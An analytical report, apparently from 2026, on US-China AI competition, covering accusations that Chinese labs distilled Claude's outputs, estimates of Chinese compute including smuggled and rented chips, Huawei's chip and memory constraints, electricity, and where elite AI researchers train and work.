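Anthropic gave no new totals for the other two, SenseTime and MiniMax. It also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly used Claude to answer some of their own customers' requests and saved the exchanges for training. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

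The US government took up the accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported.

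Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Claude Fable, which goes further than Anthropic's own account. In its September report, Anthropic describes Moonshot as using mainly Opus, an older and weaker line of models. It describes only one attempt to obtain outputs from Fable, by Z.ai, which gave up and switched to models with weaker safeguards.

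China's foreign ministry called the advisory's accusations "groundless" and credited the country's progress to self-reliance. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, for the state-run Global Times, that the commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In 2025, DeepSeek had told the reviewers of its R1 paper in *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

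The commerce ministry is right that distillation is common. The American laboratory Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. But Moonshot had released K2.5 openly, whereas Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. The American complaint is about distilling without permission, so the ministry's point does not answer it.

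### How much distillation contributes

The published counts come from the accuser, and outsiders have not verified them. They also measure attempts to copy Claude, not what the copying achieved. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from SCSP, an American think tank that wants stronger defences, acknowledges that benchmark scores alone cannot separate a laboratory's own progress from gains due to distillation.

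If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 0.3 trillion tokens, or about 1% of the text DeepSeek used to train V4 Pro. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would be about 0.001%. Either amount is too little to replace the main training run, in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. Distilled text could still make a large difference to the later stages, which use far less data and teach the model to reason, write software and use tools. Anthropic says it obtained significant gains in those skills with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected.

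The sceptical essay *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) reaches a similar view. It accepts that outputs from frontier models are an efficient way to get a new model started on reasoning, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnects found much broader use of such outputs at Moonshot and MiniMax than at DeepSeek. Both assessments predate the September figures, which make heavy use by Alibaba and Moonshot more likely.

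On this evidence, the agencies go too far in claiming that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. Copying Claude's answers does not produce a more efficient attention mechanism or a stable way to train a model with 896 experts. But Anthropic alleges that Alibaba also used Claude as a research assistant, including for work on model architecture, so American models may have contributed to some of the efficiency gains.

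### The countermeasures of autumn 2026

Anthropic now shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full trace, and has made it harder to get Claude to reveal the original. It also runs classifiers that look for large-scale copying, and can require users it finds suspicious to verify their identity. According to Zhou, Anthropic said in October that its measures had left distillers able to extract 90% to 99% less reasoning text, but had also lost it revenue and disrupted some legitimate customers. It urged other American companies to adopt similar defences, since distillers will otherwise move to the least protected model, as Z.ai did when it gave up on Fable.

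The American government had done less, and by mid-October, Zhou wrote, it had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over distillation. Bills in Congress would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models, and a Senate defence bill would extend a Pentagon ban to models distilled from Chinese ones. These bills would take some customers away from Chinese developers but would not make American models any harder to copy.

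### What should happen if distillation stops

If distillation only speeds up what efficiency and imitation would have achieved anyway, Chinese models should slip to the lag that their compute predicts, roughly eight to 11 months for a follower with one fifth of the leader's compute, and stay there. If distillation is the core of Chinese development, the lag should keep growing well past 11 months, because the laboratories would have no other way to acquire new skills as fast as the frontier laboratories do.

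The earliest evidence is mixed. Z.ai missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). On 23 November it released GLM-5.4 instead. Z.ai says a new design lets this 750-billion-parameter model match models three or four times its size. If outside tests confirm this, efficiency will have made up for at least part of the delay.

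Several things could spoil the test. Laboratories can go on training with the outputs they have already collected, so the full effect may not show until well into 2027. Rankings also change as new models are released. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that K3 fell from third place in July to ninth by mid-September only because newer models had overtaken it. The most serious problem is that new American limits on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November, just as the safeguards were starting to take effect, so either could explain slower progress in 2027. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

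Comparing skills and companies would help to separate the effect of a chip shortage from the effect of losing distillation. A chip shortage should slow progress in every skill and hurt the companies that rent the most computing power abroad. Losing distillation should slow progress mainly in coding, reasoning and tool use, the skills that Anthropic says the campaigns targeted, and should hurt Alibaba more than companies that made little use of Claude. A laboratory could also measure the effect of distillation directly by training two copies of the same model with equal compute, one with a stronger model's outputs and one without. Independent researchers could run that experiment with permission by using an open-weight teacher such as Kimi K2.5.

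## Computing power: who owns it, who rents it and who can make more

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI chips, measured by processing power. About 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is located in China, regardless of who owns it. Including chips they rent abroad, Chinese companies could use perhaps 14% of the world's total AI compute.

Researchers total the processing power of different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. An H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, performs about two quadrillion 8-bit operations a second at its peak, so a chip half as fast counts as 0.5. The unit can be misleading because it ignores memory and software. Nvidia's H20, which was designed to comply with American export rules, counts as only 0.15, but its memory feeds data to the processor so quickly that it is arguably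 better than an H100 at running finished models.

### What Chinese companies own

The 5% estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which traces chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei to their buyers. China's share has fallen because the rest of the world has bought chips faster. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google alone owns about a quarter.

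Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so a 5% share comes to roughly one million for all Chinese companies combined. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the same date. Applied to 20 million, that would be two to three million, but this is the wrong total. OpenAI's share refers to chips already running in data centres, which Epoch puts at only 12 to 16 million because new chips take months to install. OpenAI's own disclosures of its electrical capacity imply about 1.7 million:

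- 1.7 million ÷ 16 million ≈ 11%
- 1.7 million ÷ 12 million ≈ 14%

If Chinese buyers took just as long to install their chips, they had 600,000 to 800,000 running. OpenAI, which rents nearly all its compute, was therefore using two to three times as much compute as all Chinese companies together were running on their own chips.

Epoch's figure for China leaves out smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei. The last group is the smallest. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts about 200,000 H100-equivalents from Alibaba, Cambricon, Baidu and others.

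### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch estimated the flow in two ways and blended the results.

1. On the export side, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted unproven allegations, then scaled the total up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade. This gave 530,000.
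2. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers by the volume each one probably sells, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. This gave 700,000.

Nobody knows the true detection rate, and Epoch based its assumption partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators detect 10% of the trade, the real total is ten times what they have found. If they detect 80%, it is only a quarter higher.

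Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk and Epoch both built on the CNAS model, so the overlap is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A gap that large makes it unlikely that smuggling was trivial.

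Estimates of rented compute are even less certain, because cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk listed known data centres that serve Chinese companies abroad, gave each a range of possible sizes and allowed for undiscovered ones. Its central estimate was 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 0.6 to 1.8 million. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, set much wider bounds of 0.67 million and 9 million. The upper bound is the most that could be available after American laboratories have taken their share, and other customers use much of that capacity.

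ChinaTalk's full count runs as follows.

| Source of compute | Central estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 0.6–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

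A second ChinaTalk analyst instead estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for their known work, and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two analysts did not share their numbers until both had finished. Each estimate could easily be wrong by a million, so the close match must be partly luck, but it does make a total as high as ten million unlikely.

A data centre's distance from China hardly matters for training, because the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but this objection is weak. Moonshot AI has also warned that losing its overseas compute would double the time between its major releases, which suggests that rented chips are important for developing its models. The American limits on remote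 access that took effect in November 2026 may since have reduced the total amount of compute rented.

### Why published shares run from 5% to 15%

Most of the difference comes from what each figure counts. Epoch's 10% is a share by location, which it estimates from customs records and Chinese chip production. On the same basis, 72% of AI compute is in the United States. The 10% is roughly what one would expect from adding the missing chips to the ownership figure:

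- just over 5% owned, as Epoch counts it
- about 3% smuggled (660,000 of 20 million)
- about 1% from smaller Chinese chipmakers

The widely quoted 15% figure for China's share probably comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which added up the large computing clusters that researchers knew about in March 2025. Its data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and companies and countries differ in how much they disclose. The figure is also older than the others, and China's share has been shrinking. ChinaTalk's estimate of usable compute, which counts rented chips, happens to give almost the same share, 14%.

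A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. One petaflop is a quadrillion operations a second. The total is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s if officials counted 16-bit operations, but only 0.8 million if they counted 8-bit operations. ChinaTalk's own figure for chips inside China is equivalent to 1.8 million H100s.

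### The steps in making an Ascend chip

Foreign governments can cut off China's access to imported and rented chips, but not to chips that Chinese companies make at home. Huawei's Ascend line is the largest source of these domestic chips. Making an Ascend chip involves four steps, each with its own limit.

Huawei has to design its chips for the factories and memory it can get. Its main chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, contains two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Each measures about 400 square millimetres, compared with 665 for those in the previous year's Ascend 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to get more working dies from its Chinese manufacturer.

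Export controls keep SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, from buying extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints circuits with an older kind of ultraviolet light whose wavelength is about 14 times as long. To draw lines much finer than this light allows in one exposure, SMIC splits a pattern into several exposures and aligns each with the last. Every extra exposure takes time and adds chances for error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used to make Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch expects this twofold difference to last until at least 2030.

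**Yield.** Yield is the share of manufactured dies that work. If defects fall at random and any defect ruins a die, then:

yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × die area)

SMIC does not publish its defect rate, but at an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of the dies for Huawei's 910C would work, compared with 45% of the smaller dies for its 950. Making the 950 would give Huawei about 70% more usable silicon from the same wafer, but each chip would be less powerful. Based on ChinaTalk's data, a 910C is equivalent to 0.77 of an H100, and a 950 to about half.

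AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processors busy. Manufacturers stack the layers and connect them vertically, and a fault in one layer can spoil the whole stack. HBM is now the main limit on Huawei's AI chip production. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks before the United States tightened export controls in December 2024, but Epoch expects that supply to run out in 2026.

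CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is supposed to become a domestic source of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, meets specifications, compared with around 70% at the South Korean market leader, SK Hynix. CXMT therefore has to start about 2.3 to 3.5 times as many units as SK Hynix for each one it can sell. Its samples also performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. In late October, Popa, citing Reuters, reported that CXMT expected limited production within two months. On 25 November, no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026).

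Huawei has adapted to the memory shortage by splitting the Ascend 950 into two versions. The 950PR uses slower memory that is easier to get, and is meant for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. The 950DT uses faster memory and is meant for writing the answer, which requires fetching the model's weights repeatedly. The shortage has still pushed up prices. In September, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026).

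At $37,255, the 950DT is poor value for calculation. Nvidia's B300 performs more than six times as many operations per dollar, compared with about 3.4 times at the $20,000 Epoch had assumed for the 950DT. The B300 also moves nearly twice as much data to and from memory per dollar, whereas the two chips were level at Epoch's assumed price.

### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Epoch's central estimates for 2026 put Huawei behind on both the number of chips and the power of each.

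| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Combined power, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Average power per chip | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Peak 4-bit operations per second, Ascend 950 and B300 | 2 quadrillion | 13.5 quadrillion |
| Memory bandwidth, Ascend 950DT and B300 | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |

Huawei's output is just under 4% of Nvidia's. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* had forecast 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027. The Washington think tank IFP estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China, legally or illegally.

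Comparing Huawei with Nvidia alone understates the American lead, because Google also designs AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, shipped two million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than twice what Epoch expects Huawei to make in the whole year.

Even 880,000 may be too high. Epoch's estimate includes about 240,000 Huawei 950DT chips with Chinese-made HBM, which is hard to reconcile with the October and November reports that volume production had not begun. Without those chips, Huawei's total would fall by roughly 120,000 H100-equivalents, to about 3% of Nvidia's. Some of them may exist, though, because Huawei ships some memory whose maker it has not named.

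Chinese state media are more optimistic. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), published in the Global Times, reports that Huawei expects its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. But an earlier launch does not solve the memory problem. In November, Huawei was telling some customers to find their own high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the same chip, according to *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026).

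Huawei's best way to make up for weak chips is to connect more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's equivalent. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculated in 2025 that five times as many chips, each with a third of the performance, gave Huawei's system almost twice the computing power. This works for a buyer with enough Ascends, but it uses up more of the chips that China as a whole is short of.

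If Huawei had to rely entirely on Chinese HBM, Epoch expects its output to be around 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. The reason changes over time:

- In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, a gap of nearly 200 times.
- In 2028, Nvidia has 11 times as much usable HBM but gets nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, a gap of about 100 times.

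More Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would only halve the gap with Nvidia, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, China makes 18 times as much HBM as at the end of 2026 and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, which is still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028.

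### How far Chinese laboratories train on Chinese chips

Chinese laboratories widely use Huawei's Ascend chips to run models, but less often to train their best ones. Training is harder on these chips because it depends more on raw computing power and requires thousands of chips to exchange updates without long delays. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of about three Ascend 950DTs when running models, but eight to ten when training them.

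According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. In a leaked transcript from July 2026, DeepSeek's chief executive reportedly said the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's. Cunningham calculates that this would be enough to serve DeepSeek's users and do much of the later training of V4. The calculation does not show that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for V4's much larger initial training run.

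The strongest evidence for training on Chinese hardware comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham estimates that the training took roughly 33 days and 10^25 operations, about as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro's main run. Meituan did not name the chips but said they had less than 80 gigabytes of memory each, which suggests the older Ascend 910B or something similar. Outsiders cannot verify the account, though the numbers are consistent with one another. The model performs far below the frontier.

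A larger run should also be possible. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete the main training run for a model like Kimi K3 in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146, compared with five days on the same number of GB300s. But the main run may be a fifth or less of the compute a laboratory uses on a new model, since most goes to experiments and later training. Delays accumulate across that work, so a team that gets its results ten times more slowly can test fewer ideas.

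Public records don't show how common it is to train AI models on Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found only one notable laboratory, Zhipu AI, whose training documents named Huawei's Ascend chips. Developers disclosed no hardware for at least 40% of leading models. Chinese companies have reasons to advertise their use of domestic chips and to keep quiet about foreign ones, so a missing disclosure is not good evidence of which they used.

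### Electricity and the American grid

The United States has far more chips than China but has trouble finding electricity to run them. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues judge in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) that China leads in energy, while the G7 countries and their partners dominate semiconductors and cloud infrastructure.

China added roughly 540 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity in 2025, according to its National Energy Administration. The US Energy Information Administration put American additions at about 53 GW, not counting rooftop solar, which the Chinese figure includes. The tenfold difference overstates China's advantage in usable electricity, because most of its new capacity is solar and wind, which on average produce a fraction of their maximum output. Even so, China's additions are far larger than what AI needs. The 99 large AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks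 have a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, including cooling.

New power stations help a data centre only if the grid can deliver their electricity. Before connecting a site that uses as much power as a city, a utility has to check whether its lines can carry the load, and it may have to build substations or new lines. New power plants also need a grid connection, and American plants that opened in 2023 typically took about five years to go from requesting one to operating, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

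Some companies avoid the wait by generating their own power. SpaceX's AI business put gas turbines in Mississippi, across the state line from its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, possibly to get faster approval. The energy-data company Cleanview counted 59 turbines there in satellite images from May 2026. When opponents asked a court to shut them down over missing permits, SpaceX replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. Generating power this way is fast, but a legal dispute over the supply can put the use of very expensive chips at risk.

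### Whether cheap power makes up for weaker chips

Many people argue that China can make do with less efficient chips because its electricity is cheap and plentiful. To test the part about price, the table below compares Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs, with Colossus 2, which uses Nvidia's B200s and B300s. The first three rows come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Colossus 2*, and the last two are calculated from them by division.

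| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, in H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 2.1 kW | 0.85 kW |
| Capital cost per H100-equivalent | $79,000 | $32,000 |

At an assumed American price of eight cents per kilowatt-hour, running one H100-equivalent at Colossus 2 for a year costs about $600 in electricity (0.85 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.08). Horinger needs two and a half times as much power, so Huawei would have to pay 3.2 cents or less per kilowatt-hour to match that bill. The difference in capital cost is larger. Horinger cost about $47,000 more per H100-equivalent, or $9,400 a year if the equipment lasts five years. Even if Huawei's electricity were free, the $600 saving relative to Colossus 2 would offset only about 6% of that extra capital cost,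 or at most 10% if the power for cooling is counted.

Cheap power therefore does not make up for the higher cost of Chinese computing. The comparison is closer for inference, where Cunningham estimates that a 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as a GB300. But matching one GB300 takes around three 950DTs, which would cost over $110,000 at September's price, compared with roughly $40,000 for a B300.

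The argument is stronger when it is about the quantity of power. At Horinger's rate, all the Ascends that Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than 2 GW, a tiny fraction of the capacity China adds in a year. At Colossus 2's rate, Nvidia's output for the year would need almost 20 GW, excluding cooling, and most AI chips go to the United States, where factories and homes also need new power. China could power many more chips than it has. Its surplus would matter a great deal if Chinese companies could get those chips, but for now they are not short of power.

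### Memory from South Korea and chips from Taiwan

American companies also compete for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix took 50% of worldwide HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron, the only American company of the three, 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures that Popa cites. Epoch assumes that Nvidia uses about half of all HBM produced this year. Even so, Nvidia is reducing the memory of its flagship chip for 2027 because supplies are short and prices are rising. The shortage constrains Nvidia, but its output is still 26 times Huawei's.

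Dependence on Taiwan differs from other limits because it could take effect suddenly. Nvidia's plans through 2028 rely on TSMC's next manufacturing processes. TSMC has started some production in Arizona, but a war or blockade that closed its Taiwanese factories would still stop most of the supply of new chips to American data centres.

Epoch estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. The estimate traces chips through the whole economy, including the many Chinese industries that use ordinary chips in their products. For advanced AI chips, the United States is more exposed, because SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend chips in China while Nvidia's chips come mainly from Taiwan.

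But existing chips would keep working, and most of them are in the United States. If the 72% share applies to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, American data centres had about 14 million and Chinese ones about two million. At Huawei's 2026 rate of production, China would need about 14 years to make up the difference. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei could do it in about a year. A Taiwan crisis in 2027 would therefore leave the United States well ahead for some time, but an interruption lasting into the 2030s could give China the lead.

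## Talent: where researchers are trained and where they work

China trains more of the world's leading AI researchers than any other country, and by 2025 more leading researchers worked in China than in the United States. In 2022 the United States was well ahead. The United States still attracts far more researchers from abroad than China does, and more than a third of its leading researchers earned their first degree in China. Nearly all these figures cover only researchers who published papers at a single conference, so they leave out those whose employers keep their work secret.

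### One researcher, four measures

A researcher might earn an undergraduate degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a doctorate at Stanford, then work for an American laboratory in San Francisco.

| Measure | What it looks at | Lin counts as |
|---|---|---|
| First degree | The country of her undergraduate university | Chinese |
| Doctorate | The country of her graduate university | American |
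| Employer | The country where her employer has its head office | American |
| Workplace | The country where she works | American |

Most studies use a researcher's first degree as a stand-in for origin, because researchers publish their education but not their nationality. This measure is imperfect because it counts someone who grew up in Shanghai and went to college at Berkeley as American.

Researchers can also work in one country for a company based in another. ByteDance has offices in San Jose and Seattle, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, so Lin could join a Chinese company without leaving the United States. Conversely, Kaiming He, a Tsinghua graduate, and his colleagues wrote the paper on deep residual networks in Beijing, at a research laboratory owned by Microsoft, an American company. *Nature* found it to be the most cited study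 of this century, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). Kaiming He, the paper's lead author, is now at MIT and Google DeepMind.

Studies that compare where researchers earned their first degrees with where they work do not distinguish those who never left China from those who went abroad and came back. Published figures for Chinese graduates who "stay" in China therefore include both groups.

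China awarded about 1.7 million first degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States. The data firm Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, 凤凰网 reported. That is about 36 per million people in China and 41 per million in the United States. China's researchers are younger. In *China is winning the AI talent race* (March 2026), The Economist reported that 47% of them are students, compared with about 30% in the West. Excluding students reduces China's lead over the United States from 3.6 to one to about 2.8 to one.

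A large workforce matters most for putting AI to use, since thousands of companies need engineers who can adapt a model to their own work. New methods come from a much smaller group of people, and most research on talent is about that group.

### Authors at the leading conference

The longest-running data on elite AI researchers come from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the field's largest annual gathering, which accepts roughly a quarter of submitted papers. *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), by the now-closed think tank MacroPolo, traced the careers of 675 authors from the 2019 conference. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the analysis for the 2022 conference.

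Two studies have extended the series to 2025. The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026 by Binyi Yang and Damien Ma, who had run MacroPolo, is larger and traced 10,280 of the conference's 25,677 authors. According to Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, its data came from OpenReview, the submissions platform, where researchers enter their own career histories.

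The table gives a range where two studies differ.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 46–47% | 51–57% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | – | 12–13% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27–28% | 37–41% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42–46% | 32–34% |
| Authors with Chinese first degrees who work in China | 34% | 57–58% | 68–69% |

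The Economist also counted only the first author of each paper, who usually did most of the work. Of these first authors, 2,152 worked in China and 1,810 in the United States.

The two 2025 studies agree closely on the share of Chinese graduates who work in China, but differ by six percentage points on the share of authors who are Chinese graduates. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large. Even if each paper's authors all had the same background, so that 600 papers gave only 600 independent observations, the margin of error would be about four points. A more likely cause is that the Carnegie researchers could trace only authors with full career histories on OpenReview, and Chinese graduates may fill theirs in more often.

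The number of researchers in the United States can grow even as the American share falls. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022 and 5,823 in 2025. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, the number working in the United States rose by about 60% while the number in China more than tripled. Acceptance at NeurIPS has also become a looser measure of elite talent, since the conference now accepts more than twice as many papers.

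The Economist projected that top researchers in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one by 2028 if the trend of the past decade continues. If the mix of first degrees stayed as it was in 2025, reaching that ratio would require the share of Chinese graduates working in China to rise further, from 69% to nearly 90%, about the share of American graduates who work in the United States.

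### Who leaves, who stays and who returns

The Carnegie Endowment reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China "in 2025". These figures match the number of authors working in each country minus the number who took their first degree there, so they reflect decades of migration rather than moves in that year alone.

The study's ratio of 30 to one compares Chinese graduates working in the United States with American graduates working in China. Prokerala's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) misread it to mean that for every 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States, one had moved from the United States to China. If Lin returned to Beijing, the first number would fall by one and the second would not change.

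The ratio does show that few Americans work in China, and few other foreigners work there either. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* puts China's share of the workforce at 40.6%, or about 4,170 of the authors the Carnegie researchers traced. All but at most 200 of them are Chinese graduates. In the United States, about two-thirds of the authors took their first degree in another country.

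Finding out whether Chinese researchers were leaving the United States requires following the same people over time. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had undergraduate degrees from Chinese universities and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three had moved elsewhere. With only 100 people, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, which puts the low end of the share who stayed at about 80%.

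The ten who went to China had a lot of influence for such a small group. Two founded start-ups, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot AI in 2023.

The Economist found more movement back to China. Among Chinese authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. The two findings are compatible because they cover different groups. The Economist included people who studied in any foreign country and those who went home as soon as they graduated, while Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 researchers who were already at American institutions in 2019. The United States has kept most of the researchers it had, but a growing share of younger ones return home or never move there.

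About three-fifths of the Chinese graduates in The Economist's sample stayed in China for further study, more than went abroad and returned. Of every 100, about 40 went abroad and 11 of those came back. Since 68 of the 100 now work in China, returnees make up only about one in six of the Chinese graduates working there.

These shares may change as the youngest authors decide where to work. MacroPolo's workplace figures include graduate students, so a doctoral student at Stanford counts as working in the United States before deciding whether to stay. China AI Atlas, which follows Chinese AI researchers by cohort, warns that recent cohorts are huge and that many of their members have not yet decided.

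### Researchers who publish little

Conference papers are a poor guide to who builds frontier models, because the leading laboratories keep much of their best work secret. The Economist acknowledges that this may bias its comparison towards China. Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and Chinese companies that release open models have less reason to hide their methods. Google was the top institution in the 2022 data and has since fallen behind Peking University and Tsinghua, but it could have dropped in the ranking by publishing less, even if it lost no researchers.

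A fairly small number of unpublished researchers could reverse the result. China's lead of 6.4 points in the Carnegie data comes to about 1,640 people when applied to all 25,677 authors. The United States would still be ahead if the number of researchers of that standard who do not appear at NeurIPS were more than 1,640 higher in American laboratories than in Chinese ones. This is plausible, since OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-5 alone has 483 names, although some of them worked in marketing, design or management.

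Staff lists show more directly who works at the frontier, but they are few and hard to compare. The Economist found that 15% of the GPT-5 contributors had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. A leaked list of the first researchers at Meta's "superintelligence lab" described half as being from China. The GPT-5 figure probably understates the share among researchers, because it also counts other staff. The Meta list covers one new team and records where people come from, not where they studied.

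### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek names the people who work on its models, so researchers can trace the staff of a laboratory close to the frontier. A Hoover Institution study by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart, published in June 2026, covers all 356 people listed as authors on DeepSeek's seven main papers, from its early models to V4. Johnston and Zegart found career records for 271 of them, and 145 of those (53.5%) had only ever been at Chinese institutions.

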